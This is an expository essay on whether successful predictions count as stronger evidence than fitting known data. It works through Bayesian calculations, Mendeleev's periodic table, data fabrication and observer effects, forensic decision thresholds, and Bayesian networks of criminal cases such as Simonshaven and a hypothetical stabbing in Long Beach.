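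A subject who saw the ten tosses first will recite them correctly whether or not their method is reliable. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability that the method is reliable stays at 0.01, and the probability that the subject's next call is right is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

| | Called the tosses in advance | Saw the tosses first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a perfect list, reliable method | 1 | 1 |
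| Probability of a perfect list, guessing | 1/1,024 | 1 |
| Probability of a reliable method afterwards | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Probability that the next call is right | 0.96 | 0.505 |

A perfect record can be good evidence of a reliable method even when many people are guessing. Suppose 1,024 of 102,400 callers have the reliable method. Another 99 would get all ten tosses right by luck, so about 91% of the perfect records would belong to reliable callers. The argument fails only if reliable methods do not exist or are far rarer than this, as in Howson's example, where none of the computers had any chance of being reliable.

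### What the theorem assumes

Maher proves the inequality for theories in general in two steps, given certain assumptions. For simplicity, he supposes that a method is either completely reliable or no better than random.

The first step concerns the theorist's method. If the theorist used the finding to build the theory, the theory will fit it whether the method is reliable or random. If the theorist did not use the finding, a reliable method that makes a prediction about it is certain to be right, while a random method may be wrong. So when the theorist did not use the finding, a fit makes it more probable that the method is reliable.

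The second step goes from the method to the theory. Let r be the probability that the method is reliable, once we know that the theory fits. Let d be the probability that the theory is true if it fits but came from a random method. Then

P(T) = r + (1 − r) × d = d + (1 − d) × r

As long as d is less than 1, a higher r means a higher P(T). In the coin example d is 1/2, so raising r from 0.01 to 0.91 raises P(T) from 0.505 to about 0.96.

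For the result to hold, we must be uncertain about the method to begin with, since nothing can change the probability of a method that we already know to be reliable or random. O must also not be evidence about the method or the theory by itself. Maher gives an example where it is. Suppose an experimenter tosses the coin 100 times in private, shows the first 99 results to the subject if the last toss was heads, and otherwise asks for a prediction. Being asked to predict then means that the last toss was tails, so a subject who predicts the first 99 tosses correctly and then says "heads" is wrong. Maher thought that earlier predictivists had not noticed that their thesis could fail in such ways.

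According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maher showed in 1990 that the result also holds when methods differ in reliability. In *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism* (1991), Howson and Franklin questioned his assumptions and argued that his arguments did not support his view. Maher rejected their criticisms in *Howson and Franklin on Prediction*. The harder question for science is probably what to count as a method. A person who predicts a hundred coin tosses plausibly uses the same method each time, but it is less clear that a chemist's theory of the elements and the same chemist's theory of the ether come from one method whose reliability carries over.

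### A collider between design and skill

Maher gives no diagram, but one can reconstruct the argument as a network. Node O is "the theory was built to fit the data", and node M is "the theorist's method is reliable". Both have arrows to a third node, "the theory fits the data", which makes it a collider. M also has an arrow to a fourth node, "the next prediction is right".

Before we know whether the theory fits, learning O does not change the probability of M. Suppose we then learn that a subject's list of ten tosses was perfect, and we think it equally likely that the subject had or had not seen the tosses first. The probability that the method is reliable rises only from 1% to about 2%. If we learn that the subject had seen the tosses, it falls back to 1%, because seeing them explains the perfect list, just as the earthquake explained Holmes's alarm. If we learn that the subject had not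 seen them, it rises to 91%.

Even a 1% chance that the caller secretly saw the tosses makes a large difference. A perfect list then makes a reliable method only about 48% probable, because secret knowledge is a much more likely explanation than ten lucky guesses. Dates are therefore useful evidence. Nobody can have built a theory around a result that did not yet exist, so a result discovered after the theory was built rules out O, which a theorist's own assurances may not do.

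The network also shows which claims a successful prediction makes more probable. Suppose the historian uses one tax roll to identify former harbours in two villages. One historian in ten reads such rolls well, and 55% of the harbours identified by these historians are real, against 5% for other historians. Each of her harbours then has a prior of 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1, as before. If a trench in the first village contains the predicted shells, the probability of that harbour rises to 2/3. The probability that she reads tax rolls well rises from 10% to 38%, and the probability of the second harbour rises from 10% to 24%, although nobody has dug there.

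Suppose instead that a farmer had already ploughed up the shells, and she named the first village because of them. With the same prior of 10%, the posterior for a harbour there would again be 2/3. But the shells would not be evidence about how she reads tax rolls, so the probability of the second harbour would stay at 10%. In this example, prediction has an advantage only for claims that nobody has tested yet, just as in the coin example it has an advantage only for the next toss.

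### White's archer

The philosopher Roger White reached a similar conclusion in 2003 by asking what a successful fit allows us to explain. Whether a theory implies a finding is a matter of logic, and neither the theorist's intentions nor the theory's truth brings it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts White's argument with a common one that overlooks this. In that faulty argument, building a theory to fit a finding explains why it fits, but if the theory was not built that way, only its truth could explain the fit.

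White replaced this with a fact that does have causes, namely that the theorist selected a theory that implies the finding. One possible explanation is that she designed the theory to do so. Another is that her method of selecting theories was reliably aimed at the truth, as a good archer's shots are aimed at the target. Her success is evidence that her method was reliable if she did not design the theory to fit the finding, but not if she did.

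The network for this argument has the same form as the one for the coin. "She selected a theory that fits" is the collider, and design and good aim are its parents. The encyclopedia presents the argument only in words, so this graph is again a reconstruction.

White said that weak predictivism "is not controversial" and regarded his own view as strong. He argued that even someone with all the evidence available to scientists at the time could not tell exactly how reliable the scientists' instruments and reasoning were, so prediction would keep its advantage even for that person. This goes further than saying that prediction helps outsiders, and it seems right that nobody knows the value of M for certain. However, prediction still matters here only as a sign of reliability, so by the definition of strong predictivism given above, White's view is a weak one that applies to experts as well as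 laypeople.

### Lange's alternating sequence

In 2001, Marc Lange changed the coin experiment so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both subjects say that the pattern will continue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether the subject saw the tosses first then makes little or no difference to our confidence. Lange concluded that the contrast in the original example was not between prediction and accommodation as such.

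Lange explained this by the idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims so loosely connected that establishing one gives no support to the others. An irregular list of tosses looks like an arbitrary conjunction, but if someone predicts 99 of the tosses correctly, we begin to suspect a connection we have not noticed. When the tosses alternate, the connection is already obvious. Lange suggested that theories made to fit known data tend to become arbitrary conjunctions. His example was the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, who added to his theory of electricity the hypothesis that moving bodies contract, because experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Evidence for the contraction did not support the rest of the theory, and evidence for the rest did not support the contraction.

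Lange's example does not refute Maher's theorem. After 99 alternating tosses, the next result is almost certain even if the subject's method was random, so d is close to 1 and (1 − d) × r adds almost nothing. The example shows that the method's reliability matters when the data alone give little guidance about the untested part of the theory.

Lange's explanation has its own difficulty, because whether a list looks arbitrary depends on what one knows. A list of Mars's positions in the night sky would look irregular to someone who had never heard of planetary orbits. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall also describes Maher's account as "a less than optimally formulated version" of his own view. On Worrall's view, the question is whether the theory needed the finding to fix one of its details.

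### Fudging

Peter Lipton argued that people who want a theory to fit a finding may force it to fit, which he called fudging. For example, chemists once held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston, but some substances gain weight when they burn. Barnes recounts that some defenders of the theory, such as the chemist Gren, proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This made the theory fit, but the hypothesis conflicted with what people otherwise believed about matter. A theorist who does not know or use a finding has no opportunity to fudge the theory to fit it.

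In a network, this is a chain from "built to fit" to "fudged" to "true". If a reader can see whether a theory is fudged, the middle node is known, and learning how the theory came about no longer changes the probability that it is true. For example, everyone could see what was wrong with negative weight without knowing when Gren thought of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lipton replied that scientists are imperfect judges of how coherent a theory is, particularly their own, so they can misjudge how much the evidence supports it.

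Suppose 40% of theories built to fit a finding are fudged, and an expert reviewer notices 70% of the fudged ones and never flags a sound one. Of 100 such theories, the 60 sound ones and 12 fudged ones pass the review. A theory that passes still has a one in six chance of being fudged. A theory that predicted the finding has no chance of this particular fault. If the reviewer caught every fudged theory, the chance would be zero for both kinds of theory.

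Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, object that an objective account of evidence should not include suspicions, and that experts could find out whether a theory was fudged. The calculation suggests that the size of Lipton's effect depends on how often experts do find out. The effect should be small for a simple generalisation and larger for a theory with many adjustable assumptions, whose interactions few readers could follow.

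### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober identify a more specific fault, called overfitting. Measurements contain random errors, so even a true theory should miss most data points slightly. A curve that passes through every point on a graph follows the errors along with the trend, and will probably predict new points badly. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

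One safeguard is a score that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in 1973. For a family of curves, such as all straight lines, it is

log P(data | the best-fitting curve in the family) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Akaike showed that this gives an unbiased estimate of how accurately the family will predict new data. Suppose the best straight line has a log probability of −20 and two parameters, and the best curve from a more flexible family has −18 and six parameters. The curve makes the data about seven times as probable, but it scores −24 and the line scores −22. The line should therefore predict better.

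Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor chose her theory using only part of the data and then predicted the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator had all the data before she chose hers. Which theory we should expect to predict better in future depends on what else we know.

| What we know | Theory to prefer |
|---|---|
| Both proposed the same theory | Neither |
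| Both theories, with their Akaike scores | The one with the higher score |
| Each scientist fitted the data she had exactly | Penny's |
| Each chose by the best Akaike score | Annie's |
| Neither the theories nor how the scientists chose them | Penny's |

When we can calculate the scores, we can learn from them directly what Penny's success would only suggest. When we can't, her success is useful evidence, because a badly overfitted theory would probably have failed on the rest of the data. If both scientists have guarded against overfitting, Annie does better because she used more data. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often each case arises in science. Dellsén (2025) goes further in Annie's favour in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, as the next section explains.

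The last row of the table matters most to ordinary readers and is also the most doubtful. Suppose half of all scientists overfit, and a balanced theory predicts the remaining data well 80% of the time, compared with 10% for an overfitted one. Penny's success then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability that her theory is balanced from 50% to 89%. This comparison is hard to dispute, but preferring her theory to Annie's also requires comparing how probable Annie's fit would be with and without overfitting.

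Hitchcock and Sober's argument works only if Annie's fit is weaker evidence of balance than Penny's success, and there is no general reason why it should be. An overfitted curve lies too close to the points. If Annie's curve misses them by about as much as measurement error would lead us to expect, this suggests that she did not overfit. If 80% of balanced curves and 10% of overfitted ones miss by that much, the probability that her theory is balanced is also 89%. Prediction has an advantage only for a reader who knows that Annie's theory fits but not how closely.

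### Endorsement

Barnes focuses on why people endorse a theory, not on how they constructed it. Suppose the farmer's shells gave the historian the idea of a harbour, but she later found the tax roll and now considers the harbour probable because of the roll alone. She built the theory to fit the shells, so by the usual definition they are an accommodation. Barnes would count them as a prediction, because her endorsement does not rest on them. On his account, prediction is a matter of degree, since people can endorse a theory more or less strongly. The account also keeps the old rule that how someone thought of a theory is irrelevant to its merits.

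The account applies to people who treat the opinions of others as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways in which prediction helps them. When a credible scientist endorses a theory without having observed one of its consequences, the endorsement is a sign that the scientist has other reasons for the theory. If the consequence turns out to be true, that supports those reasons too. Keynes had already made the first point, but he did not say that success could confirm the other reasons.

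Barnes tests this with an evaluator called Eva. Peter endorses a theory without using observations of one of its consequences, while Alex endorses it on grounds that include them. To make the two as similar as possible, Barnes can have them give the consequence the same likelihood ratio but end with different posteriors, or give it different ratios but end with the same posterior. Barnes calculates that in both cases Eva should give the theory a higher probability when Peter endorses it than when Alex does.

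None of this requires either man to reason badly, so it differs from Lipton's worry about fudging. The argument does require that Eva lack full access to Peter's reasons. If he lays them all out and she can judge them as well as he can, his endorsement adds nothing, just as the date of the harbour theory added nothing once the historian had produced her tax roll. Specialisation makes such access rare in science, and Barnes's account is most convincing for readers outside the specialist's field.

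### Mendeleev's elements

The usual historical test of these ideas is Mendeleev's periodic table. Maher argues that chemists inferred from its successful predictions that Mendeleev's method was reliable. Before Mendeleev, few chemists trusted the search for numerical patterns among the elements. When John Newlands presented such a pattern to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried arranging the elements alphabetically. Mendeleev's table of 1871 covered 62 known elements and described three unknown ones in detail. By 1879, chemists had found two of the three, gallium and scandium, and according to Maher they expected to find the last, germanium. He concludes that it mattered that the two new elements had been predicted, since going from 62 to 64 elements could hardly explain the chemists' new confidence by itself. The Royal Society awarded Mendeleev its Davy Medal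 in 1882, before anyone had found germanium.

Scerri and Worrall checked the citation for the medal. The Society gave the medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, a German chemist who had essentially the same table but predicted no new elements. The citation praises the "marvellous regularity" among known elements and doesn't mention new ones. This is good evidence against Maher's reading of the award, though a joint citation would naturally focus on what the two men had in common.

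The historian Stephen Brush offered more evidence that the predictions mattered. After surveying journals and textbooks, he concluded in 1996 that chemists paid little attention to the periodic law until the discovery of gallium. He thought that each predicted element counted for more than each known one, but "not thirty-one times as much", the ratio needed for two predicted elements to count as much as 62 known ones. Brush ranked the law's fit with known elements first among chemists' reasons for accepting it, its correction of some accepted atomic weights second and the new elements third.

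Scerri and Worrall argued against Brush using his own figures. Of 197 journal articles that mentioned the periodic law between 1871 and 1890, 132 did not mention the successful predictions, and 33 of 76 textbooks that presented the law left them out. They also asked why the table had attracted so little attention before gallium was discovered if its fit with the known elements was the main reason to accept it. These points are a fair challenge to Brush, but the counts are weak evidence in either direction. A textbook author who accepted the table because of the predictions might still leave them out because students needed the table for common elements.

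Scerri and Worrall's best argument concerns gallium, which Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered by spectroscopy without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction. He might as easily have found it in 1868, before Mendeleev published a table, and they consider it bizarre to think that gallium would then have supported the table much less. Like Howson and Franklin's story of the private table, this argument counts against giving weight to the date alone, but not against Maher's theorem, which concerns only whether the finding was used to build the theory. If chemists had already known of gallium, though, they would have had to take Mendeleev's word that he had not used it to build his table.

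Judging how reliable Mendeleev's method was requires counting his failures, which Scerri and Worrall point out are left out of the popular story. He predicted elements lighter than hydrogen, including one with an atomic weight of 0.17 that he thought made up the ether. Scerri and Worrall cite a list of nine of his less famous predictions, of which five succeeded and four failed. Suppose a good method is right about such elements nine times in ten and a bad one once in ten. Someone who hears only of the five successes should multiply the odds of a good method by 9⁵, or 59,049. Someone who hears of all nine predictions should multiply them by 9. But many of the failures came to light long after 1882, so they cannot show that chemists were wrong at the time to expect germanium.

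## The view that fitting known data can count for more

One of the main reasons for trusting predictions more is that a theorist who already has the data can adjust the theory to fit them. Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own, because an investigator who already has the theory can skew the data.

Dellsén first argues that accommodated data are more likely to be accurate. Suppose the historian announces her harbour theory and then finds nothing in her trench. She now has a reason to report shells that are not there. A farmer who ploughed up shells before anyone had thought of a harbour had no such reason. The farmer could still have lied, and anyone can make an honest mistake, so Dellsén claims only that predicted data carry an additional risk of being inaccurate.

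Surveys suggest the risk is not negligible. Dellsén cites a review in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had. Even data that support a good theory can attract suspicion. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance implied that yellow peas would outnumber green ones 3 to 1 in the second generation of a cross, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. In 1936, the statistician R. A. Fisher concluded that somebody, perhaps an assistant, had falsified most of Mendel's data to match what Mendel expected.

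The rest of the argument is that more trustworthy data give a theory more support. Dellsén uses a rule that Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965 for evidence that one is not certain of:

P_new(T) = P(T | F) × P_new(F) + P(T | not-F) × P_new(not-F)

P_new is a probability after hearing the report. The harbour has a probability of 2/3 if the shells are really there and about 1.2% if they are not. Someone who is 89% sure of the shells should therefore give the harbour a probability of about 59%.

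Dellsén proves that accommodation leaves the theory more probable under three conditions:

- The finding, if genuine, supports the theory.
- The theory is equally probable given the finding, and equally probable given its absence, whether it predicted or accommodated the finding.
- We are more confident that the finding is genuine if the theory accommodated it.

To see why, replace P_new(not-F) with 1 − P_new(F) and rearrange:

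P_new(T) = P(T | not-F) + [P(T | F) − P(T | not-F)] × P_new(F)

The bracket is positive and has the same value in both cases, so the theory's probability rises with our confidence in the finding.

### What a small chance of fabrication does

In a network, the report is a collider. One arrow runs to it from the finding, F, and another from a node K, "the reporter knew what the theory needed". The theory's only arrow goes to F. If K is false, suppose the excavator reports shells exactly when there are some. If K is true, she also reports shells in 2% of the cases where the trench is empty. (Random errors, which do not depend on K, are a separate problem discussed later.)

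When K is true, the probability of a report of shells is

- with a harbour: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.902
- without one: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069

The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore about 13, compared with 18 for the shells, and the posterior is 59% instead of 67%. A 2% chance of fabrication matters this much because real shells are rare. After the excavator reports shells, there is still an 11% chance that the trench had none.

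The same risk would lower the pottery's ratio only slightly, from 1.5 to 1.48. The risk of fabrication therefore most weakens unexpected findings, which would otherwise be the strongest evidence. The 2% figure is only illustrative, because the surveys measured how many scientists admitted misconduct, not how many findings were false, and some who had cheated probably did not admit it.

### Why both advantages can exist

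Dellsén does not reject weak predictivism. A successful prediction may indicate a good method or other grounds for the theory, while accommodation indicates that the data are trustworthy. Which matters more depends on what the reader already knows.

The example from Keynes's diagnosis can illustrate this. In it, an outsider may not know whether the historian had a document to support her theory. The first two rows below give the earlier results, and the last two add a 2% chance of fabrication for predicted shells only.

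| What the reader knows | Shells predicted | Shells accommodated |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds unknown, shells certain | 87% | 60% |
| Tax roll produced, shells certain | 89% | 89% |
| Grounds unknown, fabrication possible | 83% | 60% |
| Tax roll produced, fabrication possible | 85% | 89% |

Dellsén distinguishes the same four situations and thinks that most real cases resemble the third row, where both advantages are present and no general rule determines which is larger. In this example, the chance of fabrication would have to reach about 19% before accommodation counted for as much as prediction. Dellsén suggests that the two advantages may explain why scientists have often shown no preference for predictions. This is possible, but opposing advantages need not be similar in size.

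A more serious difficulty is that the age of the data, not accommodation, protects against fraud. An old finding can still count as a prediction, as Mercury's orbit usually does for general relativity. The astronomers who measured the orbit decades earlier could not have slanted their figures to suit Einstein. Old data that played no part in building a theory therefore have both advantages, because nobody could have adjusted the theory to fit the data or the data to fit the theory.

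The argument is strongest for data that were already on public record, because a scientist who builds a theory from her own unpublished measurements can still drop the ones that don't fit before publishing. Dellsén's example is climate models that researchers adjust to match existing observations. Even a hostile critic cannot reasonably say that anyone faked those observations to suit the models, but can still ask how many settings the researchers adjusted.

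### Whether accommodation's faults favour prediction

Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, accepts that accommodation has problems, including overfitting, fudging and searching through data for chance patterns, but denies that they give prediction any general advantage. Syrjänen argues that prediction has its own problems and that more basic principles of evidence can explain much of the remaining difference. Where prediction still has an advantage, Syrjänen considers it modest and thinks a larger amount of accommodated data can often outweigh it.

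A successful prediction can be misleading even without fraud. Suppose the historian predicts a harbour in each of ten fields, digs in all of them and publishes only a field where she finds shells. She did predict those shells. But if each field without a harbour has a 5% chance of containing shells, independently of the others, the chance of finding them in at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten were harbours, she would be almost certain to find some. Her published success therefore favours her theory by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5.

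This is the same fault as trying ten silting rates and publishing the one that fits. In both cases, the reader needs to know how many attempts there were and cannot learn this from the date of the theory. The example supports Syrjänen's view that a more basic principle is involved, but showing that the faults are equally common in prediction and accommodation would take evidence about how scientists behave.

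Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, apply Bayesian networks to a murder case and also reject a general rule. They note that Syrjänen later judged prediction and accommodation (fitting known data) "roughly on a par", with accommodation possibly better in current conditions.

### Observer effects

People can also distort data without meaning to. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he thought made electric sparks look slightly brighter. More than 40 French scientists reported seeing the effect, but N-rays do not exist. Dellsén counts this as unintentional fraud. A more common term is "observer effect", which means that people's expectations or wishes change what they see and record.

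Good intentions do little to prevent bias. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) describes an experiment in which people compared four pairs of socks. They tended to prefer whichever pair was furthest to the right, but denied that position had influenced them.

Forensic examiners often have to make similarly subjective judgements. An examiner comparing a smudged fingerprint with a suspect's must decide how much similarity is enough to call a match, and may already know what an eyewitness said. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, uses a Bayesian network to study the effect on verdicts.

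In the network, arrows run from the suspect's guilt to the eyewitness's evidence and to the examiner's conclusion, and from both to the verdict. Thompson assumes that the eyewitness identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the eyewitness and the examiner identify the suspect, and acquits if the eyewitness does not or if the examiner rules the suspect out. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the examiner is unsure, the chance of conviction is 50%.

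The similarity the examiner perceives averages 0 for prints from different fingers, with a standard deviation of 1, and 3.52 for prints from the same finger, with a standard deviation of 1.54. The examiner reports an identification above one threshold, an exclusion below a lower one, and an inconclusive result in between.

Thompson fitted this model to a large study of fingerprint examiners and estimated their threshold for an identification at 2.97, which gives an identification a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 cuts the ratio to about 250, and lowering it to 2 cuts it to about 39. The examiner would already identify most matching prints, so a lower threshold adds relatively few correct identifications but quickly multiplies the false ones, which start from almost zero.

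No arrow runs from the eyewitness to the examiner. Thompson represents the effect of hearing incriminating information by lowering both thresholds together.

| Thresholds (identification / exclusion) | Guilty suspects convicted | Innocent suspects convicted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 / 1.75 | 53.2% | 0.61% | 87 |
| 3.00 / 1.25 | 62.4% | 1.61% | 39 |
| 2.50 / 0.75 | 69.6% | 3.48% | 20 |
| 1.75 / 0.00 | 76.4% | 8.10% | 9 |

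The drop in the last column depends heavily on the exclusion threshold and on the rule for inconclusive results. Under Thompson's parameters, lowering the identification threshold from 3 to 2 while keeping the exclusion threshold at 1.25 would reduce the ratio only from 39 to about 37. Most of the additional innocent people convicted in the table are people the examiner no longer rules out, whom the court then convicts half the time.

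Adding an arrow from the eyewitness to the examiner makes the danger of a false identification clearer. Suppose the examiner lowers the threshold from 2.97 to 2 on hearing that the eyewitness has identified the suspect. Together, the two identifications have a ratio of 0.8/0.3 × 39, or about 100. Jurors who think the examiner worked independently would multiply by 500 instead of 39 and get about 1,300. They would be counting the eyewitness twice, because the examiner has already used the eyewitness's identification to settle a doubt about the prints.

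Forensic examiners who consider the other evidence in a case may be right more often, but they make it harder for the court to reach the truth. Thompson's 2011 article calls this the criminalist's paradox. In one case, a Texas court convicted Josiah Sutton of rape because the victim had picked him out and a DNA test seemed to show that he could be the source of the sample. The victim and the DNA analyst each knew about the other's evidence. Later DNA tests cleared him.

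Lower thresholds can still be better if nearly all suspects are guilty. Thompson scores a correct verdict as +1, a false acquittal as −1 and a false conviction as −10. When 90% of suspects are guilty, the lowest thresholds in the table give the best total score. But examiners usually learn about the rest of a case from police and prosecutors, so they are badly placed to judge when this applies.

### Cutting the arrows

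The most direct remedy is blinding, or keeping investigators ignorant of the result that would suit the theory. A network can represent blinding by including a node for "the theory came before the data", with an arrow to K, and then removing that arrow. If the historian gives an excavation team a list of fields without saying which one she thinks was a harbour, the team cannot slant its report to suit her. The report's ratio then returns to 18, even though she predicted the shells.

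Forensic laboratories can do this by having a case manager talk to the police and tell the analyst only what the test requires. In DNA work, analysts can also record which genetic profiles fit a crime-scene sample before they see the suspect's profile.

Analysts need some background information, such as whether a fingerprint came from a curved surface. A common rule is to tell them only what changes the probability of the physical evidence, given that the suspect did or did not leave it. This rules out telling them about a confession. In *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) point out that the rule can still allow double-counting. For example, it lets a DNA analyst take contamination into account, but jurors who also hear about it may discount the result again. Gebharter and Sikorski argue that this would not happen if jurors understood how the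 pieces of evidence were connected.

Preregistration means publishing a hypothesis and a plan for testing it before collecting the data. It mainly cuts a different arrow, from the finding to the theory, because researchers cannot change the theory unnoticed after seeing the results. It also weakens the arrow from K to the report. If the historian has registered a plan to dig in ten fields, she cannot quietly leave out nine of them. But preregistration does not stop her from inventing shells, and everyone involved can see from the plan which result would support the theory.

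Preregistration also does not control which studies people choose to run. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* argues that researchers have an incentive to produce results that differ from published ones, and that small changes in design or analysis can alter a result. Teams may therefore register slightly different experiments and produce careful studies that contradict one another.

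Independent replication keeps the arrow from K to the original report but adds a second report that the first investigator does not control. Suppose another excavator reopens the trench and also reports shells. If each excavator would invent shells in an empty trench 2% of the time, independently of the other, the chance that both would do so is 0.04%. The two reports together have a ratio of 17.9, almost as high as the ratio for the shells themselves. Dellsén accepts that the advantage of accommodation nearly disappears when others can easily check the data, though he thinks such cases are becoming rarer.

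The second excavator must not be under the same influence as the first. The French scientists who confirmed N-rays knew what Blondlot claimed to have seen, so their reports shared a cause with his, and 40 of them were much weaker evidence than 40 independent observations.

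## The view that what matters is who knew what, and when

A defendant who has read the prosecution's file can tell a story that fits everything in it, while one who speaks on the night of the arrest has to guess what the police will find. Most people would believe the earlier story more if it turned out to fit the evidence. Legal scholars have tried to work out whether this is justified, and a Bayesian network of a murder case gives an exact answer for one example.

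### Novel facts in criminal trials

Mackor (2016), in *Novel Facts*, asked whether courts should pay special attention to facts that a party's account of the crime predicted, and whether Bayesian networks could make this practical. In a 2017 article, which Mortera and Thompson summarise, Mackor argued that an account becomes more credible when its predictions come true, especially if they would probably have failed had the account been false. Mackor drew on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a scientific research programme is progressive only if it produces novel predictions.

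A Dutch case described in van Koppen and Mackor's *A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case* (2020) shows why the idea is attractive. In August 2009, someone beat a woman to death in the woods at Simonshaven, where she had gone with her husband. He immediately told the police that a man had jumped out of the bushes and attacked them. The prosecutor remarked that the husband might as well have blamed Martians. Over the following year, someone killed two more women in the area in just this way, without robbing or raping them. A man confessed to those two murders. In his house, police found a map marked with crosses. At some of the crosses there were pits that, according to an accomplice, he had used as hiding places. One pit was near where the first woman had died.

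Van Koppen and Mackor regard this as strong support for the husband's story, because it was so odd and he told it at once. The story alone was weak evidence, since a guilty husband might well blame a stranger. But a guilty husband could hardly have known that a man who killed in this way would turn up in the same woods.

Some defendants say nothing until they have seen all the evidence and then offer an account that explains it neatly. In *The Scenario Theory about Evidence in Criminal Law*, Mackor and van Koppen (2021) compare them with defendants who give a detailed account at the first interrogation, and the police can then test that account. They ask how giving extra weight to predicted evidence would fit with a defendant's right to remain silent, and leave the question open.

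Jellema (2021), in *The values of prediction in criminal cases*, answers that prediction has several separate benefits. The most important concerns witnesses. Suppose Marcy, who was in a bank during a robbery, describes the robber as a bald man in a red sweater with a big scar across his face. Police then find camera footage of such a man near the bank ten minutes before the robbery. This strongly supports her description, because the match would be a remarkable coincidence if she were wrong. If the police had shown her the footage first, she might have described the man in it regardless of whom she saw at the bank, so her description would have a much lower likelihood ratio.

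Another benefit is protection against fudging, or forcing a theory to fit the evidence, which Lipton worried about. Jellema thinks a perfectly rational evaluator would not need this protection, because they could see whether an account was fudged. But the same evaluator should still believe Marcy more if she had not seen the footage. This seems right, because even perfect reasoning would not reveal what she remembered before the police spoke to her.

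The remaining benefit Jellema identifies is that investigators who already have a theory can choose the test most likely to expose it if it is false. The makers of the podcast *Serial* did this with the prosecution's account of the 1999 murder of Hae Min Lee, an American student. The prosecution claimed that Lee drove from her school to a shop's car park and was killed there, all within 21 minutes. The podcasters made the drive themselves and found that the timing was possible only if nothing caused a delay. Jellema notes that such evidence would be just as strong if someone had found it by accident.

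A successful prediction may also support only part of a story. In the same case, the main prosecution witness correctly told police where to find Lee's car. Jellema points out that this proved he knew something about the crime, but he could have known where the car was even if his account of who killed her was false.

### A murder in the park

Mortera and Thompson's case is hypothetical, but it closely follows one in California in which the defence hired Thompson to help assess the DNA evidence. One night, someone stabs a drug dealer to death in a public park in Long Beach. A police officer sees the defendant running from the park, and tests show that the blood on his clothes is the dealer's. A local resident saw the dealer and the defendant, and nobody else, near the park shortly before the murder. The defendant refuses to answer police questions.

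The prosecution's theory is that the defendant killed the dealer in a dispute over drugs. His lawyer says he had gone to buy drugs and saw a third man stab the dealer, who stumbled against the defendant before falling. The lawyer says the defendant ran because he was afraid that the killer would attack him too.

Two more pieces of evidence then emerge. The defendant says that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". Pacific Islanders, who include Samoans, make up about 1% of the city's population. And a consultant for the defence notices that one bloodstain at the scene came from neither the victim nor the defendant. Its DNA profile is about 300 times more probable if it came from a Samoan than if it came from someone in the other groups considered. (How they arrived at this figure is discussed later.)

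Mortera and Thompson compare two ways this could have happened. In one, the defendant describes the killer first and the DNA result then fits his description. In the other, he says the killer was Samoan only after learning of the DNA result. They expect most readers to find him more believable in the first case, and they use a network to test whether this intuition is correct and how large the difference should be.

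### The network

The first node is whether the defendant was the killer or a witness, and Mortera and Thompson give each possibility a prior probability of 50%. An arrow runs from this node to each of the four original pieces of evidence. No arrows join the pieces of evidence to one another, so their likelihood ratios can be multiplied.

| Evidence | Probability if he was the killer | Probability if he was a witness | Ratio | Probability of guilt so far |
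|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was running near the scene | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 55% |
| The victim's blood was on his clothes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 58% |
| The resident saw nobody else | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 93% |
| He remained silent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 97% |

The product is about 37.6, so the odds of guilt are 37.6 to 1. The blood barely matters, because a witness standing that close would probably have had blood on him too. Most of the case against him comes from the resident. Mortera and Thompson say these probabilities are their own judgements and invite readers to try others.

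Another arrow runs from the first node to a node for the killer's identity, which can be the defendant, a Samoan man or someone else. If the defendant is innocent, the killer was Samoan with probability 0.01 and someone else with probability 0.99. The killer's identity affects whether the unknown blood came from a Samoan.

The most important node is the defendant's claim that the killer was Samoan. It has three parents: who the killer was, whether the DNA points to a Samoan, and whether the defendant knew the DNA result when he spoke. The table below gives the probability that he makes the claim when the DNA does point to a Samoan.

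| The killer was | He knew the DNA result | He did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant | 1 | 0.05 |
| A Samoan man | 1 | 1 |
| Someone else | 0.5 | 0 |

A guilty man who knows the result is certain to say the killer was Samoan. If he doesn't know it, he has to invent a killer and has only a 5% chance of choosing a Samoan. Mortera and Thompson considered 1%, to match the Samoan share of the population, but raised it because the stereotype of Samoan men as big and tough might make a liar more likely to choose one. An innocent man who saw a Samoan killer says so whether or not he knows the result.

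When Mortera and Thompson enter the evidence in their software, the probability of guilt changes as follows.

| What the evaluator knows | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| The four original pieces of evidence | 97% |
| And that he says the killer was Samoan | 99% |
| And that the DNA points to a Samoan | 84% |
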